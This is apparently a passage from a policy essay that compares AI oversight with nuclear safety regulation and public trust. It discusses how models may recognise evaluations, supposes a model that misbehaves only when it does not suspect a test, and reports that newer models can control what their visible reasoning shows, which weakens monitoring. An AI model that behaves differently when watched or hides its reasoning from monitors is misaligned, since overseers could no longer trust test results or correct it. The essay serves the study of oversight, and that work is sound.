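In the same Gallup survey, 72 percent of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems. This was the closest any of these polls came to asking about a particular practice. The result fits the evidence from Three Mile Island, where residents trusted Penn State far more than the NRC. But people can easily approve of "independent experts" in general, and the poll does not show whether they would accept METR as independent after learning that OpenAI had chosen to give it access.

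None of these surveys can show how the Hugging Face attack or the hidden testing framework affected trust. In November 2026 the Associated Press described public anxiety about AI as growing. That is plausible, but people can be anxious about a technology without distrusting the people who oversee it.

### Where the comparison fails

People near Three Mile Island could measure krypton with a Geiger counter and compare their readings with the government's. AI has no agreed measure comparable to radiation dose. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations for the computation used to train a model. Officials can measure that, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Anyone can ask a chatbot questions, but a few conversations will not reveal behavior that is rare or that appears only when the model is working as an agent.

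The practice that raised trust most in Slovic's study was a board of local people with the power to close the plant. A reactor threatens people nearby much more than others, so it is fairly clear who should sit on its board, but the victims of an AI accident could be anywhere, and it is hard to say who could fairly represent them.

Even the record of American reactors before Three Mile Island was weak evidence about rare disasters. AI's record is shorter, and each new model partly restarts it. OpenAI shelved one model and released its successor in less than two months, while the NRC's commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on a proposal. A regulator working at that pace would often be judging a model its developer had already replaced.

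The most troubling difference is that a model may recognize a test. When AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suppose such a model misbehaved only when it did not suspect a test, and then in 5 percent of runs. The chance of catching it at least once in 100 tests would be about 18 percent, compared with more than 99 percent if it never suspected a test.

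This is a pessimistic assumption, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave exactly as it would have otherwise. AISI's result does not show that Claude Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, but it does mean that good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. The nearest nuclear parallel is TEPCO faking the operation of a broken pump during a 1992 inspection, though in that case people deceived the inspectors, and the pump itself could not adapt to being watched.

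Testers can look for such deception by reading the text in which a model works through a problem, but this is becoming less reliable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able, when asked, to control what their reasoning shows. This also weakens monitoring after release, because developers rely on the same text.

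Hatz lists further differences. Private companies have led the development of AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology at first, and software is harder to track than uranium. There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about nuclear power. Pigford and Markey disagreed about almost everything else, but both accepted that a core could melt, while many people still doubt that an AI system could cause a catastrophe on its own.

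### Why some researchers still find it useful

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, warn people off policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She adds that we also learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but if every difference counts in the comparison's favor, the comparison is almost impossible to fault. Her point about warnings is stronger, because a government that puts its AI testers under an agency that promotes AI can learn from NISA what to watch for, even though software is very different from a reactor.

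Kierans and colleagues compare AI with the way the nuclear industry handles accidents, and leave weapons out. This weakens many of the usual objections, such as that AI lacks the centralized control and clear physical limits of nuclear weapons. Kierans and colleagues also draw on aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and think each tool should be used for the kind of harm it handles best. Ee and colleagues take the principle of layered defenses partly from nuclear safety, but most of the detail from cybersecurity, where defenders expect an opponent who adapts. Drawing on cybersecurity seems wise because AI models may recognize when they are being tested.

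The technical differences between reactors and AI may matter less for public trust than for testing, because people can judge whether someone seems competent, candid and on their side without understanding either technology. Some of the best evidence about voluntary monitoring involved a piano maker and a chicken restaurant, so its effect on trust does not seem limited to nuclear power.

But people's existing view of an industry does matter, as Eiser and White found when they attributed the same news to the nuclear and pharmaceutical industries. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with an AI company.
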